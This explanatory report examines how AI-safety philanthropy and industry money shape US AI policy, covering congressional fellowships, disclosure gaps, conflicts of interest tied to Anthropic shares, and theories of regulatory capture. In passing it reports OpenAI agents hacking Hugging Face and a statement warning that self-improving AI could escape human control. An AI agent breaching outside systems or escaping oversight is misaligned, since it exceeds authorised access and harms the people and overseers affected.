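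In one of those offices, a fellow reads the amendment, works out which models it would exempt and writes the senator a memo. The senator is likely to trust the memo more than the lobbyist's page because the fellow works for her. The fellow is also there the next day, when a different amendment arrives. But the donor who paid the fellow's salary did not choose the office or the question and never sees the memo. The fellow may also conclude that the company is right.

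Funders therefore control the message when they pay for lobbying, but not the judgement of the staff they fund. A donor who wanted a particular clause in a bill would do better to hire a lobbyist, but funding a fellow would probably do more to help Congress understand a subject or get it to think about that subject more often.

Fellowships and lobbying also reach diminishing returns at different points. An office with no AI specialist gains a lot from its first fellow and less from its second, and it has limited room for more. Lobbyists can keep approaching more offices, and companies can keep paying them for years after a fellow's term has ended. Budgets don't show whether either kind of spending changed the text of a law.

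### Who has to disclose what

The law treats the five channels very differently:

| Channel | What the public can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Each organisation's quarterly spending, its lobbyists and the issues they worked on | Which side of a bill they took, and how much each member paid towards a trade group's lobbying |
| Elections | A super PAC's donors and its spending on candidates | The people behind a nonprofit or company that gives to it |
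| Staff placements | Grants from foundations, and fellows' names if the intermediary publishes them | Donors who use donor-advised funds |
| Think tanks and research | Grants from foundations | Most direct gifts from companies |
| Staff travel | The sponsor and cost of each trip | Companies that give the sponsor general support |

Election spending has the fastest disclosure rules. Once a group's outside spending reaches $10,000, the group has two days to report it. In the final 20 days of a campaign, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to one day, as PaidForPolitics' *Late money* explains. Charities' tax returns take far longer. A foundation that gives Horizon money in January can legally wait until November of the following year to file the return that shows the grant. By then, a fellow who started in the summer after the grant may have finished the placement.

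Donor-advised funds permanently hide the names of some donors, including those behind nearly half of Horizon's recorded funding. They could include safety donors, technology executives or both.

Election money on the safety side is also harder to trace. Leading the Future must name its donors because it is a super PAC, while Public First Action, a nonprofit, does not have to. When Public First Action gives to a super PAC, the filing lists only Public First Action as the donor. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, which announced its gift. Public First Action does not have to disclose who gave the other $60 million.

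Industry also has ways of obscuring money. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept reported in October that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks FEC disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Its donors' names are still on record because the corporations handled outgoing money, but the public may not learn who finally received it. The Reform Compass says Meta never announced several of its super PACs, which came to light only through federal filings.

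Trade groups are an older way for a company to oppose a popular bill without using its own name. The company can pay dues to an association that opposes the bill. The association reports what it spends on lobbying, but outsiders generally cannot tell how much came from each member.

Disclosure to regulators doesn't always help voters, either. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Leading the Future funded an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior." Public First's super PACs also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. A voter would have had to look up the sponsor, and then the sponsor's funder, to learn that these advertisements were connected to AI regulation.

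The difference in disclosure between companies and foundations is clearest in their gifts to think tanks. A private foundation must list every grant in its public tax return. A company that gives to the same think tank usually doesn't have to disclose the gift, and the think tank can leave the company's name out of its own public filing. If Good Ventures and Nvidia each gave a policy institute $500,000 for work on chip exports, anyone could look up the Good Ventures grant, but Nvidia's might never become public.

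Congressional staff travel has stricter rules. An outside sponsor can pay for a trip connected with official duties, but the House or Senate ethics committee must approve it first, and the traveller then files a public report of the cost. Companies that employ lobbyists can usually pay only for a brief visit to a one-day event. Nonprofits without lobbyists can pay for longer trips, and a company that supports such a nonprofit without earmarking money for travel generally doesn't appear on the form. Each trip has its own public record, but someone would have to go through the forms and decide which trips were about AI before either side could claim to spend less.

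### Which side reporters have examined

The complaint that industry money gets less attention had some merit in 2023. Politico's article on Horizon started an argument that has lasted three years, but its later report on the AAAS cohort seldom comes up, even though companies with products to sell funded that cohort. Part of the reason is surely that Horizon placed more people and relied heavily on one donor. A billionaire's network is also a more interesting news story than a scientific society with some corporate sponsors.

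The complaint no longer holds for elections. In 2026, White tracked the industry's contributions race by race, Bellingcat examined its advertisements, The Intercept traced its money to Delaware, and the Campaign Legal Center published a long case study. Hashim and Irwin say that reporting by Transformer, their own publication, may have helped set off the staff revolt that led Brockman to withdraw his $25 million. Reporters also covered Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, but they could report much less about the $60 million from donors the group does not have to name.

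Company gifts to think tanks have received the least coverage. Reporters have no equivalent of the FEC's database to search for these gifts and mostly depend on think tanks that choose to publish donor lists.

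## Ties between safety funders, policy staff and frontier labs

Anthropic's money is hard to classify as industry or safety funding because its founders have been close to Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, for about a decade. Critics conclude that safety philanthropy serves the company's interests. Most of the current ties are with Anthropic rather than its rivals, so Coefficient Giving is not wholly independent of the labs. But the ties do not all create the same incentives. An owner of Anthropic shares would gain from a rule that hurt only OpenAI, but would lose from one that stopped both companies from building more powerful models.

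### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy committed a $30 million grant to OpenAI. It received no shares, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from OpenAI's use of the money.

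The announcement disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman had already led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company Moskovitz ran, in 2016.

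A funder with a seat on a lab's board has a reason to defend the lab, because the funder is partly responsible for any failure of the lab's safety work. The funder also learns about problems that outsiders can't see. Neither effect depends on the lab's profits, and both have faded in OpenAI's case. The grant covered three years, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021, reportedly because his wife had co-founded a competitor, Anthropic, that year. By 2026 OpenAI's president was a main donor to the super PACs opposing safety groups, so the grant is poor evidence of anyone's loyalties today.

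### Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic matters more now. He invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021 and promised in 2023 to put any returns back into philanthropy. In 2025 he and Tuna moved a stake worth $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk. Bass (2026), a critic who posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, says the shares went to Good Ventures, make up most of its portfolio and had grown to more than $7.7 billion by September.

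His figure is unconfirmed but plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, and its market value was near $1 trillion in late November 2026. A $500 million stake that grew at the same rate would be worth about $8.3 billion, or somewhat less after allowing for new shares issued to other investors.

After a donor gives shares to a charity, a rise in the share price no longer makes the donor richer, but it does increase the charity's budget. Suppose a foundation owns $8 billion of Anthropic stock. A reporting rule that Anthropic already meets and its rivals do not might raise the company's value by 5%, a gain of $400 million for the foundation. A ban on using AI to build more powerful AI might cut the company's value by 40%, a loss of $3.2 billion. For comparison, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient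 Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year.

The percentages are made up, but such a ban would surely hurt. Mowshowitz (2026) closely reads Anthropic's stock market filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the company's core business plan is to use AI to develop AI.

Someone who cared only about the shares would therefore want rules that are mild for Anthropic but awkward for its competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic backed, could fit that description. But a funder who cared only about preventing catastrophe might also support it as a first step, so supporting the law doesn't show which motive a funder has. The same is true of chip export controls. The Washington Examiner reports that many effective altruists favour the controls for safety reasons, but the controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

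### Whether the shares could influence grantees

Bass makes the same charge against METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but he argues that it still cannot risk harming Anthropic because its funders depend on the company's stock.

That incentive is small if it operates only through the size of the funder's budget. Suppose an evaluator receives $20 million of the $2 billion a foundation gives away each year, and publishes a damning report that lowers Anthropic's share price by 5%. The foundation loses $400 million on its shares. If it spends a tenth of its assets each year, its annual grants fall by $40 million. The evaluator's proportional share of that cut is $400,000, or 2% of its grant, and few organisations would bury a major finding to avoid a loss of that size.

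The evaluator has much more to lose if the foundation might single it out and cancel the whole $20 million. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of something similar, saying it doesn't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests." A funder could also turn down PauseAI because it thinks a pause is unrealistic or the group ineffective. It would be stronger evidence if a group lost an existing grant soon after criticising Anthropic.

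A funder's shares could also make its grantees harsher on other labs. Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety group, in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Redwood was one of two outside organisations OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. A funder with a financial interest in Anthropic was therefore helping to pay for an examination of Anthropic's main rival. However, OpenAI chose Redwood itself, and probably would not have if it expected a biased report.

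Two irrevocable proxies published with Anthropic's stock market filing give Dario Amodei, its chief executive, the votes of some charities that own shares in the company (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). These charities still gain when the share price rises, but they can't claim to keep their shares in order to vote for safer policies.

The OpenAI Foundation, which also plans to fund work on protecting society from AI risks, has a larger conflict of the same kind. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of the foundation's roughly $130 billion is a 26% stake in OpenAI. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).

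### Seats on Anthropic's board and trust

In October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company. As a director, he still owed duties to Anthropic, while his job at Open Philanthropy was to fund work on the policies that would govern it.

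In September 2023, Jason Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission by choosing directors. He was also chief executive of RAND, which had received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy that spring to spend at his discretion, and he sat at one point on Horizon's advisory board. RAND said it had reviewed the trust seat for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee." Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes all the trustees in similar terms, and the trust's shares carry no right to profits.

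A trustee without shares can still become attached to a company he helps to guide, and may go easier on it when he advises Congress. But Matheny did not side with Anthropic on licensing for advanced AI, the main dispute of 2023. He recommended that Congress adopt it, while Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said in June that licensing "looks like picking winners." OpenAI's Altman was the lab chief who wanted licensing.

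The trust has gained formal power since then. It now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trustees choose their own successors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The seven founders control the vote for the other three seats, and in Mowshowitz's reading they can overrule the trust if employees join them. A seat on the trust therefore gives outsiders some influence over the company, though less than the trust's power to elect a board majority would suggest.

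### Karnofsky's marriage and his move to Anthropic

Marriage creates a simple financial incentive because couples usually share their wealth. In 2023, Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president. Forbes later estimated that each Anthropic co-founder owned about 1.8% of the company, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. That stake would be worth $18 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave each with $3.6 billion from the stake.

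Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, which Mathews and Goldman (2025) first reported a month later in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*. He went to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the dangers of its models, and led the version published in February 2026. His move replaced a conflict of interest at the funder with a more ordinary one, in which an employee helps to write his employer's safety rules, though he presumably remained friends with former colleagues.

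Karnofsky has since argued for helping companies do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down." Critics see this as motivated reasoning, since those are the safety measures a shareholder would like best. He may also believe that companies won't voluntarily adopt measures that do slow them down. Many of his old allies now want a slowdown, which goes much further than what he proposes.

### Disputed appointments at the government's testing institute

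In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Commerce Department, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, had earlier reported outrage among staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, who feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The sources may have exaggerated, and the report does not reliably show how many people objected.

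Christiano's ties could have biased him in opposite directions. He had worked at OpenAI and lived with Anthropic's chief executive, so he might have gone easy on old friends. If he was also convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, he might have been harder on every lab than the evidence justified. Staff reportedly objected to his beliefs, and selling shares or stepping aside from particular cases would not address that objection.

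Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the centre's director on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026), which quotes the Washington Post, says officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter fight with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the Commerce Department, which said it had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still going through onboarding.

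Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July, leaving NIST director Arvind Raman temporarily in charge (Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026)). In August, Representative Ro Khanna demanded to know whether the White House had forced out both men and blocked the centre from publishing findings, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found that by November the centre still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

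Removing Burns cut a tie to a lab but did not make the centre independent, because the White House has its own dispute with one of the companies the centre tests. If every past job at a frontier lab disqualified a candidate, the government would lose many of the people who know most about testing these models. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that government institutes already struggle to keep staff, and that regulators could later hire experts trained with philanthropic money. That is a fair case for funding these experts, but hiring them could also give a donor influence over a regulator.

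### Lab employees as donors

Anthropic's employees may soon have more money to give than Moskovitz. Transformer calculated that the founders' pledges came to about $37.8 billion in February, when the company was worth $380 billion. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the pledges would be worth around $100 billion, ignoring dilution. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so it has an interest in the subject too.

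Coefficient Giving wants to advise these new donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that it directed more than $200 million in 2025 from people other than herself and Moskovitz. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger told Smith. That is true of its past giving, which came mostly from a Facebook fortune, but it may become less true if Good Ventures' assets are now largely Anthropic stock and the next big donors are Anthropic staff.

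Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has pointed out that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Even without a threat, such a reviewer would know that a harsh verdict could reduce its future donations.

The nonprofits have responded in different ways. METR also refuses money from people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, takes no personal gifts from frontier lab employees. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the labs themselves. The Center for AI Safety and two research groups, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on such gifts when Transformer asked in March.

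Political donations show that employees do not always share their bosses' aims. The OpenAI researcher who gave to the safety side, whom Curi names as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, was opposing the company's president. The $401,250 that Anthropic employees gave to Alex Bores and three other candidates is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic was also funding a group that supported Bores.

### Safety groups that oppose Anthropic

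A group funded by safety philanthropy has publicly attacked Anthropic, which is evidence against the view that such philanthropy exists to help the company. The Center for AI Safety, which received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, signed a public statement against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The statement accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while the company itself warned that such AI could escape human control. The center's announcement was titled *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

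*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters, including Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had quit in September, gathered outside Anthropic's offices the next day to demand a ban on self-improving AI. Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards, one of the groups the Stanford Review linked to a coordinated network, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed."

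The disagreements extend to legislation. A draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked in October, and Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He thinks Anthropic's safety culture is better than most but still inadequate.

People who behave like this are not taking orders from Anthropic, but they may not be typical of the groups that receive most of the money. Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center for AI Safety was four years old by then, and people can protest without a grant. A funder with Anthropic shares could still prefer moderate groups, and the public would hear plenty of criticism of the company from everyone else.

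### Divestment, recusal and disclosure

Each remedy suits some ties better than others:

| Tie | Divestment | Recusal | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past grant to a lab | Nothing to sell | Rarely needed once the grant and board seat have ended | Usually enough |
| Foundation's shares | Removes the incentive | Hard, since most AI policy grants affect the company | Useful if the value is current |
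| Board or trust seat | Resignation does the same job | Can cover individual grants | Does not remove the duty to the company |
| Marriage | The couple can sell shares but not end the loyalty | Works for a few decisions, not for a whole AI programme | Essential |
| Past job at a lab | Removes any remaining shares | Can take away much of a regulator's work | Helps colleagues check for bias |
| Gifts from lab staff | The charity can refuse them | The charity can decline to review that lab | Works only if donors are named |

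Divestment would address the shareholding most completely, and Anthropic's stock market listing makes it easier, but it can be expensive. Using Bass's figure, Good Ventures would have missed a gain of more than $7 billion if it had sold a $500 million stake in early 2025. That is more than the $4.5 billion that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have promised to GiveWell's recommendations, so selling for the sake of independence might have left less money for malaria nets. Selling now would avoid most of that loss and give the foundation enough cash for several years of grants, though it would give up any further rise in the shares.

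Recusal works badly when a person's whole job concerns a few companies. If Burns had recused himself from decisions about his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, he would have had no part in testing their models as the centre's director. Tim Stretton's objection to Horizon's placements, taken literally, would bar a fellow who specialises in AI from nearly all the work the office wanted help with.

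Disclosure is much easier. Open Philanthropy did it well in 2017 by telling readers who lived with whom. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from" in Horizon's case. A senator tracing the funding behind a fellow's memo would need to know that Horizon paid the fellow, that Good Ventures paid Horizon and that Good Ventures may own billions of dollars of Anthropic stock. Horizon could disclose all of that in a few lines on each fellow's public profile, except for the money that reaches it through donor-advised funds.

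## What would count as capture, and how it could be shown

Shares, marriages and past jobs can give a funder a motive to steer AI policy, but they don't show that anyone did. Critics often call such steering capture, a term economists and political scientists have argued over for half a century. Nearly all of their work is about companies. Much of it also applies to donors, but not the part that makes corporate capture easiest to spot.

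### Stigler and the railways

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash has the drawback that newcomers will claim a share of it. He thought American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, when the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But existing refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refinery.

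Stigler tested the theory on truck weight limits. By the early 1930s every state had them, and trucks were taking business from the railways. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Concern for the roads can't easily explain that rule, since a truck does the same damage whichever stations it serves.

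Most of Stigler's evidence was weaker than that. He thought researchers should infer a law's purpose from who gained from it. The economist Roger Noll later objected that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

### Three tests for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard. They speak of capture only when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

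1. Give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the special interest.
3. Show that the special interest meant this to happen, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few people who allege capture show all three. In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to adopt the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that Olney expected it. Open Philanthropy's 2022 statement that its fellowship was open to people who shared its interest in catastrophic risk likewise shows what the funder intended, but not what any fellow did.

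Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, the special interest has made the regulation worse, but it is still better than no regulation. If donors had tilted a reporting law too far towards catastrophic risk and the law still did more good than harm, repealing it would be the wrong remedy. In "corrosive" capture, an industry gets rules weakened. An AI company that persuaded Congress to override good state laws could be doing this, so the tests apply to both sides of the dispute.

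Some writers use "capture" far more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who applies the term to any process through which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, safety donors have very probably engaged in capture, but so has every civil rights group that ever got a clause into a bill, so the term no longer implies wrongdoing.

### Cultural capture

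American financial regulators often sided with the banks before the crisis of 2007–2009, and many of them seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets served the public. To explain this, the law professor James Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that people also adopt views for reasons that have little to do with evidence or personal gain. They trust people they see as part of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), and people they know and will meet again (relationships).

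Kwak cites laboratory experiments for each of these. In one, researchers named some participants "stars" more or less at random, but said the choice was based on their answers to a trivia quiz. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the institution's regulator.

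Kwak expects cultural capture where the issues are technical, the outside group has high status and a social purpose that officials can identify with, and the two sides are alike and know each other. A Horizon fellow meets most of these conditions better than a bank lobbyist does. The fellow may have a doctorate in a subject nobody else in the office understands, wants to prevent disasters, and spends time with the senator's staff. But for the funder to influence the office this way, the fellow must first have picked up the funder's outlook, and the office must then pick it up from the fellow.

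Capture is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to produce them. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he admitted that the hard part was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology." A virologist's worry about engineered pandemics, for example, may come from knowledge of viruses rather than a funder's influence.

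Lancieri and Zingales describe a related mechanism, the "Chomsky effect", in which an interest group benefits without having to change anyone's mind, because officials choose experts from a pool of people who already hold convenient beliefs. The name comes from Noam Chomsky's argument in *Manufacturing Consent* that advertisers' money helps congenial media companies grow, and that those companies then pick journalists who share their views. When a BBC journalist objected that he was free to write what he liked, Chomsky said he didn't doubt it, but that the journalist wouldn't have had the job if he had believed something else. Critics make the same argument about the pool from which host offices pick their fellows.

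Lancieri and Zingales suggest comparing an appointment with what the politician promised voters. A senator who campaigned on AI safety and hires a fellow worried about AI risk is doing what she said she would. If she instead campaigned against regulation, then sponsored a licensing bill six months after the fellow arrived, someone should ask why she changed her position.

### What AI policy experts said about companies

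Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked people who work on AI policy how companies influence it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with congressional staff, academics, think tank staff and others, but nobody then employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI. The channels that came up most often were:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
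|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Andreessen and Sacks fear strict rules that shut out start-ups. Only three interviewees discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said such barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer thought that more technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. If so, fellows might soften some of the rules that their critics blame on them.

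These opinions come from Wei and colleagues' small, non-random sample and are almost three years old. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed, and describe the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a threat to the rule of law. Neither group set out to measure the influence of safety donors. Wei and colleagues mention that outsiders pay for some government jobs, and cite Politico's report on the technology companies that funded congressional fellows, but not its article two months earlier on Open Philanthropy. They did the work at RAND, which has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy.

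### A donor with nothing to sell

Philanthropic capture would be capture by a donor with a cause instead of by a regulated company. Stigler allowed for this when he wrote of an industry "or other group of like-minded people" using the state. In a footnote, Carpenter and Moss say that activists could capture a regulation if they valued safety, for example, more than the public does. A few people who care a great deal, whether oil refiners or philanthropists, can also outlast millions who care a little. Kwak's three mechanisms don't require the group seeking influence to have a product to sell.

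Capture is harder to show when the donor doesn't profit from the policy. An investigator can work out how much an oil quota is worth to a refiner, but a donor who fears a catastrophe makes no money from a safety rule. The only sign that the rule serves the donor's interest is that the donor wanted it, which is true of anyone who campaigns for a policy. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is an exception, because a critic can look for a financial gain there, much as Stigler would have done.

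Lancieri and Zingales's "screaming test" fails in a similar way. They reason that a rule that protects consumers must hurt the industry a little, so if companies don't complain, the rule is probably useless or helps the industry. California's stricter AI bill of 2024 passes this test because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, but those companies would have complained just as loudly about a rule that donors had pushed too far.

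Intent is in some ways easier to show for donors than for companies. Open Philanthropy published its grant for the fellowship, and people who pay for policy staff usually hope to affect policy. But Carpenter and Moss require an industry to push regulation away from the public interest "actively and knowingly", and someone who sincerely believes he is preventing mass death is not knowingly harming the public. Taken literally, this requirement would mean that a sincere donor can never capture anything, which seems to conflict with the footnote about activists. It seems more sensible to require that the donor intended the policy, whether or not he saw the harm.

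Whether donor influence counts as capture then depends almost entirely on whether the resulting policy serves the public interest. Suppose donors win a licensing rule that costs the economy $10 billion a year, and the catastrophe it guards against would cost $50 trillion. If the rule lowers the chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 each year, it is worth $50 billion a year, and the public gains $40 billion a year overall. If it lowers the chance by 1 in 100,000, it is worth $500 million a year, and the public loses $9.5 billion a year. Nobody can measure probabilities that small for an event that has never happened, so two people could agree about every grant, placement and memo and still disagree about whether this was capture.

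Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the public interest can be defined by the laws Congress has passed. That works reasonably well for an agency carrying out a law, but it is little help in judging a fellow in a Senate office, where the argument is about what the law should say. Experts also disagree about what AI regulation should aim for. Wei's interviewees named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

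Critics can still make a testable claim. An ethics researcher, for example, might say that well-informed citizens would want Congress to deal with biased hiring software before engineered pandemics, and agree to drop the charge of capture if a properly run citizens' panel decided otherwise.

### Evidence that is hard to explain away

Whether a fellow changed a bill at all is a simpler question, and researchers have a method for it. In process tracing, they look for clues within a single case that fit one explanation better than its rivals. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, complains that scholars often invoke the method without applying it rigorously. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* lists four kinds of test, which might look like this for a fellow and a clause in a bill:

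| Test | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The fellow once wrote an essay in favour of such clauses | Adds a little support |
| Hoop | The fellow arrived before the clause did | A pass proves little, but a failure nearly rules the fellow out |
| Smoking gun | A dated draft shows the fellow proposing the clause before anyone else | A pass is strong support, but a failure proves little |
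| Doubly decisive | Records show that the senator had rejected the clause, and changed her mind only because of the fellow's memo | Confirms one explanation and rules out the rest |

Investigators seldom find evidence of the last kind. The Texas truck limit comes close, because it is hard to see why anyone but a railway would want it. Most of what reporters have published about Horizon is nearer to the first two rows. Bordelon showed that fellows worked in the offices that were writing AI bills, which is what one would expect if the fellows shaped the bills, but also if senators who were already writing them asked for help. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, likewise warns that a policy can match a company's wishes through ordinary representation or coincidence.

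Collier's *2019 Addendum* to his article points out that more than one explanation can be true. For example, a senator may have wanted a clause on biological weapons for years, and a fellow may have made it workable.

### An invented case, with numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much each clue should change an investigator's mind. For example, an investigator might start with a probability of 0.3 that a particular fellow is the reason a Senate bill includes a clause requiring developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons.

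She first learns that the fellow worked in the sponsoring senator's office. If the fellow was responsible, the chance of finding this is high, say 0.9. It isn't 1, because the fellow could have worked on the clause from a committee or another senator's office. If the fellow was not responsible, the chance is still 0.5, because offices that write AI bills are the ones that want AI fellows. The new probability is:

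(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.44

The fact that made headlines in 2023 raises her estimate only slightly, and she still thinks it unlikely. If she had found that the fellow never worked there, her estimate would have dropped to 0.08.

She then finds an early draft of the clause in the fellow's hand. Fellows who shape a bill often do it in conversation, so even if this one was responsible, the chance of finding such a draft is only 0.3. If the fellow was not responsible, it is 0.02. Starting from 0.44:

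(0.44 × 0.3) ÷ (0.44 × 0.3 + 0.56 × 0.02) ≈ 0.92

Finding the draft raises the probability so much because it is 15 times as likely if the fellow was responsible as if the fellow was not, whereas the fellow's presence was only 1.8 times as likely. If she had searched and found no draft, the probability would have fallen only to 0.36.

The figure of 0.02 is the most doubtful. Senators tell their staff what to write, and a fellow may have typed up a clause that the senator had already chosen. If that happens often enough to make the figure 0.15, the draft raises the probability to only 0.61. An investigator would therefore want to know who first suggested the clause as well as who wrote it down. The result also depends on the starting probability, and someone who began at 0.1 would end at 0.75 with the original figures.

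Critics sometimes rely on many small clues instead of one good one. This can work if the clues are independent, since five such clues, each as strong as the fellow's presence, would together outweigh the draft. But a fellow's Horizon salary, Horizon training, friends from Horizon and desk in the senator's office all follow from Horizon having placed the fellow there, so together they should count as roughly one clue.

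### Influence, bias and capture

Even at 0.92, the investigator has shown only influence, meaning the bill would have been different without the fellow. That influence may be good, as when a fellow notices that a computation threshold leaves out reinforcement learning and gets the mistake fixed.

Bias means that the advice leans one way for reasons other than the evidence. A single clause can't show bias, so researchers would need to compare many memos by fellows with memos on the same questions by staff without donor funding, and check which were closer to the evidence. Bias can also exist without influence, if a fellow writes lopsided memos that the senator never reads.

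Suppose an investigator is 92% sure that a privately funded fellow was responsible for a clause in a policy. If so, she sees a 50% chance that the clause would not exist without the donor's money, since the office might otherwise have hired someone with the same idea. If that is also true, she sees a 30% chance that the clause leaves the public worse off. The probability that all three are true is 0.92 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 14%. To establish capture, she would also have to show that the donor intended such a policy and that the same thing had happened repeatedly.

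## Which enacted AI rules can be traced to funded staff and advisers

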